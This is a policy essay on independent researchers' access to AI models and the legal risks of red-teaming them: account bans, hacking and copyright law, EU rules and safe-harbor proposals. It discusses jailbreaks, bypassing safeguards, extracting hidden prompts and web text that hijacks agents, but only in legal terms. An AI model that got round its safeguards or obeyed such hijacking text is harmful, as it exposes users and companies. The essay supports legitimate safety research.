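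Weak security complicates the argument. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Such a company has good reason not to create more accounts with deep access. But refusing academics won't protect it from the attackers Irving had in mind, who could go after its employees or servers.

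Trade secrets are harder to protect while still answering researchers' questions, because the training details that can help a competitor can also explain why a model misbehaves. Companies could show researchers these details in confidence and let them publish only their conclusions, but this would make the work harder for others to check. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies also withhold training data because of legal and reputational risks. Security controls don't reduce those risks, since a company may fear what an honest researcher would find.

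The case for privacy is strongest for user conversations, which can contain medical or financial details. But OpenAI's own researchers study these conversations and promise to publish only aggregate results without names. An outside group could work under the same rule on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's staff would need to take time to supervise the work, and a leak would hurt the company more than the outside group.

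Misuse is a serious concern with models that lack safeguards, because someone could use them to plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Companies already give these models to evaluators they trust. Giving them to university researchers too would require someone to vet the researchers and secure their computers, which is reasonable for a study of biological weapons but excessive for a study of how models flatter users.

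Hurel and colleagues argue that companies restrict access more than they need to because they have poor information about the risks. This explanation is plausible because the companies have no common standard for what an evaluator may see, although participants from both AI companies and evaluation groups had an interest in a framework that would make access easier to arrange. A standard would help companies that are already willing to grant access, but it wouldn't give other companies a reason to open their models to critics.

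### Legal duties to provide access

European law goes further than voluntary programs. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet this duty. It includes a commitment, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate.

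As written, this covers most of what Charnock and colleagues asked for, but its effect depends on the meaning of "sufficient" and "appropriate", which the Code leaves open. A company could claim that API access is sufficient for a test that an evaluator thinks requires access to the model's activations. Companies may also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show another way that they comply with the act.

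The Code helps academics only if they qualify as external evaluators and work on the risks it covers. A university group that tests whether a model can assist with cyberattacks has a good chance of meeting the second condition. The student with the medical chatbots may not meet it, because flattery about a false medical belief might not count as a systemic risk. She can cite the commitment in a request, but it gives her no general right to study the model.

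The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a more direct route, although to different material. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply through a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify. The company therefore can't reject a project just because it dislikes the question, though it can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens security or trade secrets.

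Harrington and Vermeulen concluded in 2024 that the law could cover AI products that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into their platforms. Two European research and advocacy groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had already asked Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot chatbot. Such a request could provide records of real conversations that companies otherwise don't share. If a chatbot falls under the law, the student could ask how often people discuss medical beliefs with it and how it responds.

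The law was written for platforms, so it is poorly suited to getting access to a model's weights or activations. It applies to an AI developer only if the developer runs or supplies a large enough service, however powerful its model is. Even then, the researcher must tie her request to a risk that the service creates in the EU.

Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a program in which a body independent of the developer would decide which researchers get access to a model. The Digital Services Act provides for such a body for platform data. No equivalent exists for the internals of closed models, and the Code of Practice still leaves the company to arrange access to them. An independent body could select researchers without regard to whether their results might embarrass the company, while the company kept the weights on its own servers. The body would need technical staff and the authority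 to settle disputes about trade secrets. Companies could still refuse to take part unless the law required them to.

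## What legal risk does a red-teaming researcher run?

Most academics who red-team closed models have no special agreement with the company, so they open an ordinary account and accept terms of service that forbid some of what they plan to do. The most likely penalty is losing the account. A lawsuit under computer-access or copyright law is much less likely but could cost far more. A researcher who generates sexual images of children could go to prison, whatever her reasons.

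The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements, based on the wording of the laws and a small number of recorded cases.

| Risk | Likelihood | Possible cost | Research most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Moderate, and higher for repeated attempts to defeat safeguards | Lost fees, an interrupted study, no access for other projects | Red-teaming of closed models |
| Claim under computer-access law | Low, but higher after a ban | Legal fees, damages and, in principle, prosecution | Tests that extract hidden information or continue after a ban |
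| Claim under section 1201 | Very low for tests that only use prompts | Legal fees and $200 to $2,500 per violation | Breaking encryption for reasons other than security |
| Prosecution over illegal material | Serious for anyone who makes or keeps it | Prison | Tests of whether image generators produce sexual images of children |

### Losing an account

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and its terms of service make that policy part of a contract. If a customer breaks the policy, the company can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms of popular systems prohibited many standard red-teaming activities, such as bypassing safeguards or getting a model to produce hate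 speech or misinformation. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told users not to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatened "legal action or a permanent ban".

Those terms date from 2023 and 2024, and companies revise them often. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that company policies still barred researchers from bypassing the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had made limited exceptions for some safety research.

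The risk depends on the topic. The student studying medical chatbots mostly asks ordinary questions and repeats a false belief, so she probably breaks no rule. A colleague who tests whether the same chatbots will help someone plan an overdose probably breaks one, although both study the safety of medical advice.

Longpre and colleagues know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney suspended the most. They withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many people lost accounts, what they had done or whether they got the accounts back. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They are red-teamers who want companies to protect such work, so they have a stake in the problem but also know it unusually well.

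In one openly described case, the artist Reid Southen worked with the AI researcher Gary Marcus to study whether Midjourney copied copyrighted images. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

According to Longpre and colleagues, such fees quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block a researcher's credit card and email address. A few hundred dollars is little compared with the cost of testing an advanced agent. Delays can do more damage, as can losing access to a model the researcher needs for other projects. If a company closes a student's account just before a conference deadline, the student may miss the deadline even if the company later restores the account. In the 2024 review, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared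 to have an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

Red-teamers often study Meta's open-weight Llama models instead, partly because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, nobody can suspend a downloaded copy.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer "without authorization", for example with a stolen password, and people who exceed the permission they were given. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a company that suffers certain kinds of loss can sue. A researcher with her own account has permission to use the model, so the dispute would usually be about whether she exceeded that permission by breaking the terms of service.

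The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a licence plate database that he had access to for his job. Prosecutors argued that his improper purpose meant he had exceeded his authorized access. The Court held instead that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his reason for searching it didn't matter under this law.

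The reasoning in *Van Buren* helps red-teamers. A customer who sends a forbidden question is still using a service she is allowed to access, even if the company dislikes her purpose. She may have broken a contract, but that alone doesn't look like hacking under *Van Buren*.

The decision applies less clearly when a prompt makes a model output hidden information, such as the company's private instructions or personal data from its training texts, because a language model has no folders with separate permissions. The company could argue that the hidden text is off-limits and that the safeguard is a closed gate. The researcher could reply that she sent text through an interface open to every customer and received a response. The Court also left open whether a contract can put information off-limits or only a technical barrier can. If a contract is enough, a company could argue that its terms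 of service put some information off-limits.

Continuing after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that a company had violated it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook expressly withdrew permission. The case predates *Van Buren* and didn't involve research, but it suggests that a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position than one who breaks the terms for the first time.

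In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as work to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. A study of how attackers could steal data through a chatbot fits that definition, but a study of the chatbot's racial bias or flattery may not. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher.

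Longpre and colleagues cite legal action against conventional security researchers as evidence that the danger is real. Their example from generative AI is the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain evidence. A company in a major lawsuit has much more reason to make such an accusation than one that has received a bug report from a university. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would sue an academic, but it shows that a company may call testing "hacking" when the results threaten it.

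Britain plans to add a legal defence to its Computer Misuse Act, but *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research and the law, reports that the defence would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers.

### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption protects good-faith security research, but AI researchers worried that it didn't cover tests for bias and other harmful outputs.

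In the proceeding that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. An advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included several of Longpre's co-authors asked for broader protection. They wanted it to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and synthetic sexual images. The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

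Groups representing software companies and copyright owners objected that the exemption was far too broad. Two organisations that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs warned that it could apply to disc players with AI features. Opponents also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

In its recommendation, *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office agreed about the terms of service. It required supporters of an exemption to show that section 1201 itself was preventing their research. The law defines circumvention as avoiding, removing or disabling a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must normally require information or a process, such as a password or decryption, before it gives access to the work. The Office applied this definition to three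 barriers that researchers had described.

- **Accounts.** A password check does control access, and hacking it could violate section 1201. But a researcher who logs in with valid credentials hasn't circumvented the check, even if she opened the account after a ban or uses it to break the terms. The Office noted that most district courts take this view of valid credentials.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They require her to hold back, not to supply a key, so they don't control access in the way the law means. A researcher who spaces out her requests is also complying with the limit.
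- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training don't require a special key either, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets an answer. On the evidence it had, the Office found that a model processes a prompt written to elicit a forbidden answer in the same way as any other prompt.

The Office also thought the research was probably lawful under copyright's fair-use rules. It was concerned that granting an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar research outside the exemption was illegal. The Librarian adopted all of the Office's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgement on the value of the research,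 which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The researchers lost their petition, but the Copyright Office's reasoning gave them a useful legal argument. An analysis from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, co-written by Harley Geiger, who had spoken for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, called that reasoning good news. If a company threatens to sue a researcher over prompts, the researcher can cite the Office's view that section 1201 doesn't apply. An exemption would have been safer, because a court could still disagree with the Office.

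The decision also left several questions open. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits. But it argued that a researcher circumvents a technical measure if she gets a model to reveal instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. The Office thought, on the evidence it had, that this was unlikely to be circumvention. It did not decide whether copyright protects AI models at all.

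Geiger and his co-author warn that breaking encryption or copy protection to study AI probably remains illegal when the purpose isn't security. This could affect a researcher examining a model locked inside a commercial device. The Copyright Office considered only online services, because supporters of the proposed exemption had given no example of section 1201 obstructing research on devices or open-weight models.

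Researchers still worry about such an unlikely claim partly because the damages could be large. A company can seek $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted 10,000 prompts as separate acts, the minimum would be $2 million. However, courts must cancel the damages if a nonprofit university proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking this law. They may reduce an individual's damages on the same grounds. The 2024 decision makes this defense much easier to argue. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain, which rules out most academic work.

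The U.S. Copyright Office invited researchers to try again with evidence that section 1201 had harmed their work, and the next proceeding has begun. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the first comments on new or expanded exemptions are due on December 7, 2026. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption until October 2030 except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue.

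### Material that is illegal to create

Most of what a red-teamer elicits from a model is offensive or dangerous but legal to possess. Making or keeping sexual images of children, however, is a crime. American federal law includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, so a researcher who asks an image generator for such a picture may commit a crime if the generator produces it.

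Good intentions are not a general defence. Federal law has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That defence may protect a person who comes across an image by accident, but not a researcher who needs hundreds of outputs to estimate how often a safeguard fails.

Longpre and colleagues point out that a company can promise not to sue a researcher but can't protect them from criminal liability. They recommend that governments issue clear guidelines on testing models for illegal content and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers, possibly through legislation.

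In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. Without authorisation, developers risk breaking the law by checking whether their own safeguards work. An academic would need to be authorised or work with an authorised organisation.

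For an academic without such authorisation, the law stops this kind of testing altogether, and more money or deeper access to the model would not change that. But researchers can still study related questions. In 2023, a Stanford team led by David Thiel found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. The team compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation helped verify the matches. This work could show that a dataset contained abuse images, but not how often a finished model would produce new ones.

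### Does fear change what people study?

Longpre and colleagues report that fear affects what researchers study and publish. Researchers wait to see what others get away with and then copy their methods. Some choose less sensitive problems, studying harmful text instead of images or tool-using agents. Others, unsure how a company will react, share a discovery only with close contacts, which delays warnings and makes the research harder to reproduce.

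Longpre and coauthors base these observations on informal discussions with one another and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who decided against safety research, including those who feared legal liability. The omission could make deterrence look rarer than it is. However, people campaigning for legal protection may notice and remember examples of fear more readily than others would. The discussions are good evidence that some researchers change their plans, but they can't show how many.

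The Copyright Office looked for a specific study that section 1201 had prevented or ended and found none. It considered this significant because a legal claim against the researchers looked weak. NTIA gave more weight to academics who said that the law discouraged them even apart from the risk of suspension. The supporters had good reason to present a cancelled project if they knew of one, so the lack of an example suggests that section 1201 rarely stops research by itself. But researchers may have dropped ideas early and left no record, and suspensions and other laws may also deter them.

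There is better evidence that account suspensions change studies. The Office examined *Masterkey*, a study of the safeguards on commercial chatbots. Its researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments and ran a smaller experiment on it, partly because Ernie was designed mainly for Chinese and partly because repeated tests led to account suspensions. They didn't mention legal liability as a reason. They also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and didn't report any trouble.

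Fraud law caused more trouble for a project described in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025). The researchers wanted to test whether commercial online age-verification systems made mistakes when participants wore simple disguises and presented various identity cards. They worked with a legal clinic and designed the study to avoid unauthorized access, which dealt with the CFAA. But the study would still have involved giving the systems false information, partly by using government identity documents, and this raised problems under anti-fraud laws.

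This is only one project, and its use of identity documents made it unusually risky. Xiao and colleagues argue that many tests of AI systems raise similar legal questions, since researchers may use false names, create misleading accounts or lie to a model. They note that a 2006 book on phishing research dismissed the legal risk because researchers don't intend to benefit from the deception, but they think the question is harder than the book suggests.

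Most red-teamers probably have little to fear from the main federal fraud law, the wire fraud statute, which requires a scheme to deprive someone of money or property by deception. A student who pretends to be a patient when talking to a chatbot is very unlikely to meet that definition. Someone who invents an identity to get free API credits comes closer, because the credits are worth money.

Silva found many papers on red-teaming, so legal risk has clearly not stopped the field, but its effect on which models and topics researchers choose is harder to measure. Even without legal risk, researchers would have reasons to choose Llama, because open-weight models are convenient and internal access to closed ones is hard to get. We therefore can't tell from Llama's popularity how much of the shift towards it is due to fear.

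Universities may also be more cautious than their researchers. Klyman and colleagues note that some institutions review a project's legal risks before it starts, and that terms of service can cause problems at this stage. A university lawyer may block a test that no company would have sued over, because the university gains little from one paper and would have to pay to defend a lawsuit. Xiao and colleagues could discuss their plans with a legal clinic, but a doctoral student without that help may find it easier to choose another topic.

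## Would a safe harbor remove the legal risk?

A safe harbor would reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but researchers are more likely to lose an account than to end up in court. In the best-known proposal, Longpre and colleagues therefore ask AI companies for two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. They published it in March 2024 alongside an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed.

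### The 2024 proposal

The first promise is a legal safe harbor, in which the company agrees not to sue or threaten to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes no claim under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

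The second is a technical safe harbor. The company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts and doesn't restrict research just because the results could hurt its interests. It also sets up an appeals process and restores wrongly suspended accounts. Both promises cover everything the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice, whereas older safe harbors usually cover only security flaws.

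In return, researchers test only the systems the company has opened to testing, and they avoid disrupting the service. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes other people's private data, they must stop testing, report the flaw and delete their copies of the data. That rule makes sense for a hacker who stumbles on a customer database, but a researcher measuring how often a model leaks personal data might have to stop at the first leak.

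Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of the legal promise to be that the company is not the only judge of good faith. In a lawsuit, the researcher would have to justify her conduct to a court. For account access, they suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each organisation would get its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. A company that won't share control over access could instead let researchers appeal suspensions.

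Longpre and colleagues also sketch a procedure that combines registration with appeals:

1. The researcher registers her name, institution, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics she plans to test.
2. If the company flags her account, it looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend her.
3. If she has registered, the company checks that she belongs to a recognised research institution, that her prompts fit her plan, and that she hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
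4. If she passes but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and explain its reasons to her institution or supervisor.
5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The company can ask her department whether it stands by the work.

This would be a big improvement on a ban without explanation. But a student suspended just before a conference deadline could still miss it while waiting up to 30 days for a decision. The check on institutions could also exclude independent researchers such as Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, who co-wrote the proposal.

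A company that only promises not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account. If it only promises to keep accounts open, it can still sue over what the researcher did, and a cautious university lawyer may still block the project.

### The precedent in software security

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have had similar promises for years. A company's vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders what they may test and how to report a flaw, and often includes a safe harbor. GitHub, a platform for sharing code, treats research that follows its policy as authorized under the CFAA and promises not to report good-faith violations to the police. HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programs for other organisations, introduced standard wording for such promises in 2022. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors and the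 US Postal Service among the organisations that offer protection. Since even a defence ministry offers a safe harbor, an AI company probably could too.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research gives AI researchers more protection than its definition of "security" suggests. The department says that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law. This applies whether or not the work counts as security research, so it should also help someone who studies flattery or bias. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing CFAA charges.

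The policy's effect is harder to judge. When the department announced it, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith security research. If so, the policy changed few prosecution decisions and mainly reassured researchers. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* also found it unclear how far the department's approach would change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the policy but objected that it left researchers exposed to civil suits and to state hacking laws, some broader than the CFAA (EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022)).

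Some testimony suggests that the reassurance worked. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy made security researchers comfortable doing their testing but doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Cohen is in a good position to know what researchers worry about, but her company also sells services that depend on their willingness to test.

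### What companies have adopted

Before the letter came out, OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In its bug bounty policy as of July 2024, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed the policy. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if users reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise, as Longpre and colleagues noted in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

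The letter had less visible effect. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Since then, companies have paid for more outside testing without giving academics much more protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in its computer systems but excludes red-teaming of its models. The bug bounty rules it published in May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. It invites people to report jailbreaks by email,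 but does not clearly promise that it won't penalise a student for how she found one.

Anthropic's separate program for jailbreaks, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, gives selected participants free access to a model and pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to a wide range of harmful questions about biology. Participants have permission to attack the model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. These terms may suit professional bug hunters better than doctoral students, who need publications more than prize money.

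OpenAI's newer program rewards people who find, for example, text on a website that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI's legal promise may still cover a flaw that earns no reward, but researchers have to compare several policies to find out.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to replace this patchwork with standard wording for AI. It covers unwanted outputs and safety bypasses as well as security flaws. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them against third-party claims. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and not to withdraw protection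 retroactively. These terms come close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announced commitments don't include keeping accounts open, though the exemptions would give a company less reason to close one.

The framework can help academics who study frontier models only if the developers of those models adopt it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, and in May 2026 the AI safe harbor setting was blank in the public record of its bug bounty. A blank setting gives researchers no protection, though it doesn't mean Anthropic refused. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside testing.

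HackerOne also cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal for coordinated reporting of AI flaws. Coordination matters because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Anthropic currently asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. The researcher must then follow each company's rules and deadlines, and a company whose models she didn't test may never hear about the problem.

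### Protection in Europe and the United States

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise no legal or technical retaliation, such as lawsuits or account suspensions, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must respect user data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise only protects evaluators to whom the company has given access for studying systemic risks, so a student who simply opens an account can't rely on it.

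In the United States, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked Congress in 2024 to protect AI researchers by law. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about social media, already contained a safe harbor for people who study those platforms. The three wanted Congress to add services such as OpenAI's API, which they thought the bill's wording probably excluded. They also proposed expanding a Defense Department bug bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. The bounty would give researchers permission to test only the models in that program, so people whom no company had invited would still need a law to protect them.

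### Testing four companies' chatbots

Suppose the student studying medical chatbots extends her study to four companies. She asks each chatbot for harmful advice, including how to plan an overdose, and intends to publish the results and name the companies. The table shows how much each protection would reduce her risk if all four companies adopted it and she followed the rules.

| Risk | Promise not to sue | Promise not to suspend | HackerOne's framework | Justice Department policy |
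|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | No change | Much lower, with an appeal | Probably lower | No change |
| Lawsuit by one of the companies | Almost none | No change | Almost none | No change |
| Lawsuit by somebody else | Slightly lower | No change | Lower, with the company's support | No change |
| Federal hacking charge | Much lower | Little change | Much lower | Much lower |
| State hacking charge | Lower | Little change | Lower | No change |

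Together, the two promises would remove most of her risk, but the four companies probably wouldn't all make them. If only two did, she would have to either accept the risk of testing the other two or leave them out and lose half of her comparison. If many researchers left out companies that hadn't made the promises, the published record would be misleading. Companies that welcomed testing would accumulate papers about their chatbots' bad advice, while companies that threatened researchers would look safer than they were.

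She might also have to wait to publish. If each company had a 90-day confidentiality period, a flaw she found in the last chatbot would delay the full comparison by three months, though she could write the paper in the meantime. Anthropic's bug bounty rules require researchers to wait for written confirmation before they disclose a flaw, with no fixed limit on the wait. She might be able to publish how often each chatbot gave dangerous advice and withhold the prompts, since percentages don't help anyone plan an overdose. But the 2024 proposal doesn't specify whether such percentages count as details of a vulnerability.

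No safe harbor would protect a researcher's career, because a company could keep every promise in the proposal and still decide not to hire her. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

### Objections

One objection to a safe harbor is that people who want to misuse a model will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on a person's conduct rather than their identity, so anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses it. An impostor would also need a research institution to vouch for them. This reply is convincing for studies of bias or bad medical advice, but less so for studies of biological weapons, because a review after the event can't take back instructions that a model has already given. For those studies, a company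 has good reason to approve researchers in advance.

Safety testing can add risk, because some attackers are less capable than a foreign government and would benefit from a published method or a protected account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre therefore go too far when they argue that it creates no additional risk on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. The 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues is more careful. They believe that the benefits outweigh the risks of misuse but acknowledge that the trade-off needs more empirical analysis.

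Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic can change its bug bounty policy at any time, and after a change the old rules apply only to flaws that researchers have already disclosed. They would not cover a student who is halfway through her experiments and has disclosed nothing yet. Longpre and colleagues suggest modelling registration partly on Twitter's 2021 research program, which Twitter has since shut down.

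A contract is harder to withdraw than a policy on a website. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbor into the agreement between a company and its evaluator, but warns that negotiating it could make such agreements slower and more expensive. A nonprofit with a lawyer can negotiate such an agreement, but a student usually can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbors that cover both lawsuits and accounts, and treats public promises by companies as a first step before legislation. Such promises would help students sooner because each student wouldn't have to negotiate one.

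The last objection is that a company can't bind prosecutors or third parties. This is true, but both the CFAA and section 1201 depend on whether the researcher had the owner's permission, so a prosecutor will struggle to prove a violation if the company authorized the research in advance. A company's permission doesn't help when the output itself is illegal, as with sexual images of children, or when the researcher has harmed someone else. In those cases, only legislators or prosecutors can protect researchers from criminal charges.

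### Does protection lead to more research?

The evidence that safe harbors increase research is mostly testimony. Researchers say that fear changes what they study, and Cohen says that the Justice Department's policy made security researchers more comfortable. HackerOne describes its older safe harbor as widely adopted, but the number of companies that adopted it doesn't measure how many additional flaws people found because of it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre say that much existing red-teaming comes from groups with direct connections to the companies, in reply to the objection that plenty already happens. If they are right, a safe harbor would help less well-connected researchers most, and a count of papers could miss part of the benefit.

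In early 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic safety research, while Anthropic continued to exclude red-teaming. Researchers could test the effect of this difference by comparing how the number and subjects of independent studies of each company's models changed afterwards. The comparison would need care, because OpenAI's models were already more popular with red-teamers and both companies kept releasing new models. A company could run a better experiment by offering protected accounts to a random half of the researchers who applied and then counting what each half published.

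## Does ethics review slow safety research?

Researchers who experiment on people need approval from their university's institutional review board (IRB), even if an AI company has already let them test its chatbot. The student with the medical chatbots would need this approval to test whether people make better choices with her improved model. Most safety research never goes to an IRB, because it studies models rather than people. Studies that do go to one usually get an answer within a few weeks.

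### What counts as research on human subjects

American universities follow the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations issued in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017. It binds institutions that accept federal research money or agree to follow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting or intervening with them, or uses private information that readily reveals who they are.

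A researcher who trains a probe on an open-weight model has no human subjects, so she doesn't need approval. Running models on old public text doesn't require approval either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used archived debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. It recruited no participants and reports that it needed no IRB approval. Research on chatbot logs also falls outside the rule if the users aren't readily identifiable, though the Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to re-identify people in anonymous data.

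Testing whether a chatbot manipulates people is clearly research on human subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three online experiments in which people talked with language models. All participants gave informed consent. Committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did a board at the UK AI Security Institute.

It is harder to say whether paid testers are human subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) discusses a project that hired people online to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot. The Common Rule covers information *about* a person, and these testers mostly supplied information about the chatbot. Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers like these belong to the research team, because researchers could do the same task without becoming subjects of their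 own study. But the project also sorted the testers' offensive messages by type, and someone could use that data to study which testers were most inclined to be offensive.

Universities define human-subjects research differently. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about products or policies might not count, while Loyola University's guidance included any published research that involved interviews, surveys or observation. A red-teaming project might therefore need approval at one university but not at another.

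Neither interpretation addresses the most likely harm to testers, distress from reading disturbing outputs for hours. Whether the rule applies depends on what the researcher learns about the testers, however upsetting the work is. They become human subjects if she records how the outputs affect their mood. Otherwise, they may be protected only by employment law and whatever support she chooses to offer.

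### How long review takes

Applications take one of three routes. Low-risk studies can be exempt. These include harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance, as long as their answers are anonymous or wouldn't hurt them if leaked. The name is misleading because, as Kaushik and colleagues point out, researchers can't declare their own work exempt. In expedited review, one or more experienced board members assess a study that poses minimal risk. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board.

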